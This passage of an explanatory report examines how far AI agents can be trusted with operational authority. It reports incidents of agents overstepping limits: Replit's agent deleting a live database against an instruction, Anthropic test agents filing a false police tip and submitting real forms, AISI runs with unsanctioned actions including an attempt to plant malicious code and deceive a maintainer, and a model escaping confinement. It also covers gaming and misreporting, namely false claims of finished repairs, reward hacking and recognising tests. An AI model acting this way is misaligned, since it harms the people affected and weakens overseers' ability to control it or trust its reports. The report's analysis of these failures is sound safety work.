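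Lemkin published screenshots in which the agent admitted what it had done. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, apologised, and called it unacceptable. A named user and the company therefore agree that an AI agent deleted the data against an explicit instruction, which makes the evidence stronger than in the Cost Explorer case. The agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked", is much weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its motives without having reliable access to them.

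Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's permissions still covered the live database. Replit responded by separating its users' development databases from their live ones. Now an agent that ignores a freeze should be able to damage only the development database.

A more doubtful case arose in Sweden in October 2026. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the raw footage survived but a backup had failed, so editors have to start again. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from November to 2027.

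TV4's explanation changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first cited a technical failure and said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director then denied that an independently acting AI agent was involved. Later the channel announced that an investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

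The claim that AI was involved comes from anonymous sources in one newspaper, and the broadcaster that denies it hasn't published its investigation. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Cost Explorer, where Amazon at least accepts that engineers were using an AI tool. "The human factor" also doesn't rule out an agent, because giving an agent permission to delete the only edited copy of a television series is a human mistake.

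### Literal and excessive pursuit of a goal

An agent can do something people didn't intend while trying to complete the task they set. It may follow the wording of its instructions but miss their purpose, or it may keep looking for a way around an obstacle when a person would have stopped and asked.

Training can encourage both. If the score in reinforcement learning depends only on whether an alarm clears, a model gets the same score for silencing the alarm as for repairing the fault. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. An instruction can cause the same problem when the system is in use, because the person giving it states the result they want but leaves out most of what they want to preserve.

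Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* in October 2026. It divides several cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on a web tool. Anthropic describes their effect on the world as minimal.

In one test, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to interact with arbitrary web pages. It used a form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, claiming that it had seen a suspect. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but didn't mention forms. The model had permission to submit the form and broke no explicit rule, though no tester would have wanted it to make that claim.

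In another test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the practice copy failed to open or closed by accident, the model found the real website and submitted the real form. iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees this as part of a pattern in which a model facing an impossible task or a broken tool looks for a way around it instead of stopping.

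Not every case fits that pattern. Haiku 4.5 also submitted a form several times after the testers had told it to stop before the final confirmation, apparently because it predicted that one more screen would follow. A more careful model with the same goal would have avoided this mistake about how the website worked.

Outside bodies confirmed parts of this account. The Philadelphia police disclosed the false tip themselves, and a State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications, all incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its safeguards.

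### Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend tested an agent in an ordinary job. In the spring of 2025, the company and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They instructed it to make a profit and let it look for suppliers, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers through the office chat system. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

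The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Customers talked the agent into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. For a while, it asked customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the model to run such a business.

The agent was instructed to make money, but it gave up profit to please its customers rather than overcharge them, as one might have expected. Anthropic suspected that the agent's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. A model's training can conflict with its instructions, sometimes in ways the operator hasn't considered.

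The agent lost money without ever exceeding its permissions, because it was allowed to set prices and make purchases. Its small budget limited the damage. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models, better tools and compulsory checks had mostly ended the loss-making weeks, though people could still persuade the agent to consider some very bad deals. These results come from one shop, run by the model's maker, with customers who enjoyed teasing the agent, so they can't establish how agents behave in business generally.

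### How often agents leave their scope

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set seven models a cyber-security challenge in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent). In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

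Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 left the scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), compared with 1 of 35 (about 3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan, so they aren't 19 separate lapses. The runs weren't fully independent either, since some agents used material that an earlier agent had left in public. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published two days after AISI's announcement, gives a total of 17 actions, 15 of them by Mythos 5, while AISI's own page gives 19.

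AISI's test conditions were also unusual. It allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs an error in the task led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But in other runs an agent went outside its scope when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. The testers hadn't specifically told the agents to leave the internet alone or not to manipulate people, because they thought models with safety training wouldn't need such instructions.

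IST reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about 1 run in 23,500, compared with AISI's 1 in 12, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. All of AISI's agents could reach the internet by design, whereas Anthropic's were connected through a misconfiguration and had been told they had no access. In many of the 141,006 runs, Claude probably had no way to reach a real system.

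A useful rate would be the number of lapses divided by the number of runs in which a lapse was possible. Neither organisation gives that figure for agents doing ordinary maintenance, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

An explicit instruction doesn't always keep a system to its task. IST describes an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its confinement so that it could publish them on a public site.

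### False reports of completion

A supervisor who doesn't watch each action depends on the agent's account of what it did. The same model writes that account, so its mistakes about the system may appear there too.

In the two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. One of them asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret, and then to delete the email containing the password. She wasn't Ash's owner and had no authority over the email account. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after some discussion it proposed resetting the whole account, checked that she agreed, and went ahead.

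Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had removed only the email software on Ash's machine, which the owner then had to reinstall. The agent may have reported success because the command itself ran successfully.

Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. They set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they occur, and they used an early, unreliable version of the software, so we can't infer from these cases that most reports from agents are false.

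A false report in a control loop does harm because it stops people from looking for a fault. If an agent moving users off the Dublin servers reports that none remain while a tenth are still connected, an engineer may switch the servers off. She needs a measurement that doesn't pass through the agent, such as the traffic counters at the network's entry points.

False reports can also make things look worse than they are. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the deleted database, but when he tried, it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that still existed.

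Agents sometimes report their own mistakes. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of notes and hadn't restored them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The warning was accurate, and it helped because he could recover the files from another copy in Dropbox. This is first-hand testimony from a named person, though the loss was small.

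### What it costs to remove a permission

Amazon, Replit and Anthropic all responded to these incidents by restricting access or adding checks, not just by rewording their instructions. These measures take people's time, and a simple example can show when they are worth it.

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 maintenance tasks a year and has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a destructive choice in each. If its role permits deletion, it will make an average of one harmful deletion a year (1,000 × 0.001). If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. More than a third of teams in this position would get through the first year without an accident, and some of them would conclude that the role was safe.

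If the company removes the permission to delete, the agent still makes the destructive choice about once a year, but the access system blocks the command. Of the 1,000 tasks, 20 do require a deletion, and these go to a person. At 15 minutes each, they take 5 hours a year.

The company gains if the expected loss it avoids exceeds the cost of the extra work:

N × p × L > n × t

Here N is the number of tasks, p the chance of a destructive choice in each, L the hours of work lost to one deletion, n the number of tasks that go to a person, and t the time each of those takes. With the figures above, removing the permission saves time overall if a deletion wastes more than 5 hours of work. Even a small outage can take longer than that to repair.

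The result depends heavily on p, which tests can't easily establish when it is so small. If the true chance is 0.001 per cent, the company can expect one harmful deletion in a hundred years, and each would have to lose the company more than 500 hours of work to justify the restriction. Some deletions would lose that much. According to The Insider, Aftonbladet's source put the loss of the Swedish television season at several hundred days of work.

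People make mistakes too. If the person who handles the 20 deletions gets one in a hundred wrong, that adds 0.2 harmful deletions a year, so the restriction prevents 0.8 instead of one, and the break-even point rises from 5 hours to 6.25. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't do the same damage another way. Taking away the command that deletes a database achieves little if the agent can still overwrite every record in it.

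## What test results can and cannot predict

Whether a permission is worth removing depends on how often the agent makes destructive choices. Companies usually estimate this by testing the agent before giving it authority. If the tests go well, they infer that the agent will also work in operation.

That reasoning is sound if the company has run enough trials, the trials contain the same mix of situations as real operation, and neither the agent nor the system it controls has changed since. These conditions are hard to meet together, partly because the system has more time to change while the company collects more trials.

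### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent handles 300 test incidents without a failure. It may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for 300 trials to reveal it. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

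(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the agent takes 5,000 actions a year, the tests are compatible with up to 50 failures a year. The agent may fail far less often, but the tests haven't shown that. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 clean trials. If one of them fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the company would need about 470,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

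The trials also have to be independent, because an agent that repairs the same recorded incident 300 times has shown only that it can repair that incident.

Agents that fail often are much easier to detect than those that fail rarely. An agent that fails one time in five has about a 90 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten trials.

For the most dangerous systems, testing would take far too long to show that they are reliable enough. Aviation often uses a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli studied this problem at NASA and concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't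 measure reliability at the level such software needs.

They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix faults, also require excessive testing. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem either, because the reliability calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and two programmers who misread the same requirement may well write the same fault.

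Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that science can justify only "relatively modest" claims. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

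These positions are compatible, because whether testing is enough depends on how reliable the system has to be. A shutdown program that has to work 999 times in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, which a determined team could run. An agent that restarts web services doesn't need to meet aviation's target, but its owner still has to set a target for it.

### Rare conditions

Suppose that 99 per cent of an agent's cases are ordinary and it fails in 0.1 per cent of them. The remaining 1 per cent are unusual, and it fails in 30 per cent of those. Its overall failure rate is

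0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.00399

or about 0.4 per cent. Three quarters of the failures come from the one case in a hundred that is unusual.

A random sample of 300 cases would contain about three unusual ones, and the agent would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of handling all 300 without a failure. If the testers leave out the unusual cases, perhaps because they are hard to build, they will measure a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent, a quarter of the real rate. Running more trials would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

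The mix of cases can also shift. If a storm raises the share of unusual cases from 1 to 10 per cent, the failure rate rises to about 3.1 per cent, nearly eight times its normal level. Such failures tend to happen together, which usually makes them harder to deal with than the same number spread over a year. For example, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and left a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets.

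Testers can test a known rare condition separately. In this example, 300 clean trials under the unusual condition would put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate under that condition, and of 0.01 percentage points on its contribution to the overall rate. Such a test takes little effort, but someone has to think of the condition first. The makers of the anti-theft device that stranded rental cars on ferries could easily have tested it on a ferry, but they would have had to think of doing so.

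### Changes after the tests

Test results apply to one version of the agent working on one version of the system. When a company replaces the language model behind an agent, the new model may do better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled. The old trials are still some evidence, since the tools and instructions may be the same, but the company can't use the 3/n formula to calculate how much.

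The system an agent controls may change while the agent stays the same. Suppose engineers in Dublin make a payment service depend on a database in Frankfurt. An agent that has safely drained the Frankfurt data center many times could now stop payments in Dublin by doing it again.

Gradual change, which engineers call drift, is harder to notice because nobody announces it. Users might slowly switch from reading text to watching video, so each request puts more load on the servers. A learned controller trained on last year's traffic would then underestimate how much capacity a drain needs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list drift among the main difficulties of using AI at Google, whose production systems change constantly.

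Frequent change also limits how much evidence a company can collect. An agent that handles 20 incidents a day needs 150 days to complete 3,000 cases without a failure, enough to put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on its estimated failure rate. If the service changes substantially every month, the company can collect at most 600 cases on each version, and the upper limit can't fall below 0.5 per cent. Google's main reason for giving agents more authority is that it expects code changes to increase fourfold. That increase would also make evidence about the agents go out of date sooner.

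Even a repair made after a failed test changes the system. Engineers can rerun the failed case to check that the repair works, but they also need to repeat some of the cases the agent had already passed.

### AI agents on operations benchmarks

Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier benchmarks for repairing online services. AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts one if the alert clears. In principle, an agent could satisfy ITBench's rule by silencing the alert.

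Incident-Arena uses a stricter test. It starts a complete copy of a business application, such as an online shop, and introduces a fault while simulated users keep sending requests. The agent has one hour and limited permissions to find and repair the fault. The repair must then pass every automatic check. The checks measure errors and response times for three minutes, restart the affected service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and confirm that the agent left protected data alone and stayed within its permitted scope.

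Ten AI models made 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 64.3 per cent, at one of its higher reasoning settings. Astra averaged 59 per cent across all its settings, and the ten models together passed about 35 per cent of their attempts.

In 448 attempts, about 15 per cent of the total, the agent failed because it changed a setting that the task didn't allow it to. Of the 439 changes that the researchers could trace, 261 affected a different part of the application from the one with the fault, and 51 altered protected database settings. Every change took place in a disposable copy, and the counts don't measure damage. On a live service, some of the changes might have done no harm and others could have started a second incident.

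Finding the fault was often easier than completing the repair. Agents carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59 per cent of those attempts passed. Some agents stopped while a backlog was still draining or corrupted records remained. Others spoiled a correct repair, for example by correcting a limit on database connections and then raising it past its safe maximum.

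The agents' reports were also unreliable. In 595 attempts on tasks with several faults, the agent carried out only part of the solution. It declared the repair complete in 549 of these attempts, but only 15 of the 595 passed. So the false reports that Shapira and colleagues found in their small experiment also occur with much newer models, and they are common on this benchmark.

Giving the models more time to reason helped little. For the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average cost of an attempt more than doubled between those settings.

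Other benchmarks point to similar weaknesses. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems with realistic background noise and faults that affect several parts at once. Agents' results differed by up to 40 per cent between kinds of failure, so a single average can hide the conditions in which an agent does badly. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), where agents must keep a service running while new faults arrive and overlap, the best system scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often located faults but rarely repaired them in time as the load increased.

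Few tests compare AI agents with people. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent. The benchmark covers only one kind of database, but it suggests that skilled people can solve problems that current agents fail to solve.

These scores don't estimate how often an agent would fail in a real job. Incident-Arena uses tasks chosen to expose weaknesses in the best models, and 13 of the 20 involve the same chat application. A company whose incidents are mostly full disks and stuck programs might see far better results. The scores are still good evidence against letting these agents repair difficult faults unsupervised, because it doesn't take thousands of trials to show that a system fails a third of the time.

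If agents improve until failures are rare, benchmarks of this size will stop being useful for deciding how much authority to give them. Astra's attempts cost $3.28 on average, so 300,000 would cost about $1 million, which a large company could afford. Finding 300,000 different incidents that resemble real ones would be harder.

Unlike a fixed program, an AI agent may recognise that it is being tested. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing tests from real use, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. They wrote the instructions for their own tasks in plain text, without the formatting typical of AI-written documents, to make the tasks look less like a test. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently during it, but it weakens the assumption that the model will behave the same way in real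 use.

### How Google scores its agents

Google can test its agents on its own past incidents, which resemble their future work more closely than any public benchmark does, but the right answer for each incident is hard to establish. Besides the expert-checked Golden data, Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe two grades of label that take less effort to produce. Bronze labels come from simple automatic rules. Silver labels also come from programs, but Google measures how well they agree with the experts' answers and requires a minimum quality.

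Wrong labels distort an agent's score. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, an agent that always picks the right remedy will score only 95 per cent. An agent that makes the same mistakes as the labelling program will score too high, which is more dangerous. Google therefore has experts check a varied sample of incidents and uses their answers to estimate how far the agent's observed score is from its true one.

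Every night, Google runs its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, against an expert's approach. A fixed program scores the final remedy, which has to match the verified answer exactly.

The score for the remedy has two parts. Precision is the share of the agent's proposed remedies that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct remedies that it finds. An agent that proposes a remedy in 60 of 100 incidents and is right in 57 has a precision of 95 per cent and a recall of 57 per cent. For an agent that acts alone, precision matters more, because an engineer can handle an incident that the agent leaves alone, but a wrong remedy changes the live service.

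Testing on recent incidents helps detect drift, since an agent that has fallen behind the current system should start to score worse. It also makes the sample smaller, so it includes fewer rare incidents. A longer history would include more of them, but many would come from systems that no longer exist.

Tests on past incidents also can't show what the agent's remedy would have done, because the service has already recovered. They compare the agent's remedy with the recorded one, so a different remedy that would have worked just as well counts as wrong. A matching remedy may earn full marks even if the agent would have stopped too soon or gone on to make a harmful change, as agents did in hundreds of the Incident-Arena attempts. Google partly makes up for this in live use, where AI Operator checks whether the alert clears and a separate gateway checks whether each change succeeded.

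The language model that grades the investigation can also be wrong. When Fu and colleagues used several models to look for cheating in their trials, the models sometimes agreed poorly. Google's exact match on the final remedy is a sensible protection against such errors, because an agent can't pass it with a persuasive explanation.

### Waymo's record on public roads

The best evidence that operating experience can justify trust in a learned controller comes from Waymo, whose cars carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars rely heavily on AI, although they can send requests for advice to a person at a remote centre.

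Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It divides crashes into eleven types and compares the rate of each with the rate for human drivers in the same areas, based on police records. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

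Waymo has since applied much the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It publishes these newer figures itself, along with the data others need to check them.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

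An independent study also finds a large difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report even tiny bumps by driverless cars to the federal government, whereas people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

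The size of the benefit depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, which it adjusts for unreported crashes and for the busy streets where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, based on police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 for its cars in the city. Even compared with the lower human rate, the cars have about half as many injury crashes per mile, although the two figures cover different years. The cars do seem to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the exact percentage is less certain.

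Neither comparison provides much evidence about deaths. In the data Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had an average of 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and about a one-in-three chance of having none. By the 3/n formula, Waymo's record is consistent with a rate of up to 0.06 per million miles, almost three times the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to report a separate comparison for deaths.

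The record also covers a limited range of driving conditions. Both comparisons leave out motorways, and none of Waymo's main cities gets much snow. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 3 per cent higher than for human drivers, but it was based on only two Waymo crashes, so it means very little. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a careful person would. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

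Waymo has changed its software many times during these 271 million miles, and its figures combine all the versions, so they can't show that the latest version is as safe as the average. Waymo evaluates each new version separately before using it on the road. The long record is therefore evidence about how the company develops and approves software as much as about the software in today's cars, and that evidence would be weaker if the process changed significantly.

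This record doesn't show that other companies' vehicles are safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system meant to drive without human supervision, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 skills they examined and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Tests that look for dangerous situations differ from ordinary driving, but the gap is far too wide to treat self-driving cars as one technology with one safety record.

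AI agents that repair online services don't yet have a public record comparable to Waymo's. Waymo publishes its mileage, a federal order requires it to report crashes, and police records provide a crash rate for human drivers. Google's account of AI Operator gives no error rate. Companies also rarely publish how often their own engineers make an outage worse, so even a precise failure rate for an agent would be hard to compare with that of the engineers it replaces.

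## The human supervisor as a fallback

A fallback is the person, simpler program or manual procedure that takes over when the controller fails. Tests can't rule out every rare failure, so organisations usually keep a person in reserve. A person is an attractive choice because people can cope with situations nobody planned for. But once something has gone wrong, the supervisor has little time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the damage spreads.

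Suppose an agent wrongly drains Dublin at the evening peak, and the extra traffic will overload Frankfurt 12 minutes later. The on-call engineer sees the alarm after 5 minutes. She needs 7 minutes to work out that the agent moved the traffic, 1 to decide to bring it back, and 3 to do so. She makes no mistakes, but she finishes after 16 minutes, which is 4 minutes too late. The fallback works only if

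t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) ≤ t(available)

Deciding faster would save the supervisor a minute at most. Draining Dublin in stages, as Facebook does, would help more, because Frankfurt would take longer to overload.

Even with plenty of time, the supervisor can fail at any of the four steps. If she gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, she succeeds in about 81 per cent of incidents (0.95⁴).

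A human supervisor will find it hard to notice a fault when the controller compensates for it. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk on automation in software incidents, J. Paul Reed describes an autopilot that keeps an aircraft straight despite a faulty rudder. It corrects more and more until it reaches its limit and switches off. The aircraft then suddenly swerves, putting the pilots in danger on a flight that had seemed normal.

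Understanding the problem takes the engineer longer because the automation has usually acted before anyone is called, so she has to work out what it did as well as what was wrong in the first place. She then has to decide what to do, but several alarms may point to different procedures, or no procedure may fit. Carrying out her decision may require a command she last used two years ago. If the controller is still running, it may also undo her correction.

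### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covered conventional automation in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult ones.

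One of those tasks is taking over by hand. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has long been watching an automatic system may control the plant like a beginner. If the readings then look odd, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. Operators take over mainly when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual, but their skills have probably faded by then.

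A human supervisor who takes over from an automatic system needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor who has to take over immediately doesn't have that time.

The other main task is monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from around 1950 which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

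Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If a company installs the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to assess the results either.

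Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) mentions one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. An operator who has no chance to practise manual control has a very boring job with a lot of responsibility.

### Experiments on attention

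Bainbridge's paper is mostly an argument, but *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested part of it. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a conventional automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well the participants caught the malfunctions that the routine missed.

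For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching what it missed, which the researchers called complacency. Since some of the constant routines were poor, people may stop checking a system just because it behaves consistently, even if it isn't very good.

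Participants who only had to monitor caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The sessions lasted only as long as Bainbridge's half-hour limit, so this result need not contradict her. A researcher also has to make failures fairly frequent to measure anything in 30 minutes, while a good controller may run for months without one. The experiment is more informative about divided attention, which is relevant here because an on-call engineer who supervises an agent usually has other work.

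In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, which runs from −1 to 1. With more automation, performance was better while everything worked (τ = 0.51) but worse when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (τ = −0.34). People were also less aware of the state of the system (τ = −0.29).

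The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. At Google's L2, an agent proposes a drain and an engineer approves it. She still makes the final decision, but she no longer works out the remedy herself. If the result applies to her job, some of the loss will have occurred before the agent is allowed to act alone.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss this meta-analysis, doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. Like Perrow, they think that complex technologies differ in kind from simple ones, so results from a laboratory task may not carry over to a control room. The experiments also had conflicting results. Some showed no trade-off, and in others people did best with a medium level of automation.

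### Doctors who work with AI

Field evidence about working with AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The AI helped the doctors spot adenomas but did not control the examination.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the hospitals introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

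Detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but its true size is uncertain. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways the analysis missed.

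It also isn't clear that the doctors lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget a well-practised technique. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that constant use of such tools can make doctors "less motivated, less focused", which sounds closer to complacency. The difference matters because practice restores a lost skill but may do little for attention.

This does not mean that patients were worse off overall. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) notes that numerous trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI. The fall would matter most when the AI was unavailable, which is when a hospital that treats its doctors as the fallback relies on them.

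### The assumed pilot of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots as the fallback for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on its 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. MCAS was conventional automation that followed a fixed rule, not AI.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) they tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when the reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors passed a threshold, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

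Boeing expected MCAS to act wrongly on rare occasions and assumed that pilots would deal with it. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published after the crashes, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the normal controls and immediately relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser.

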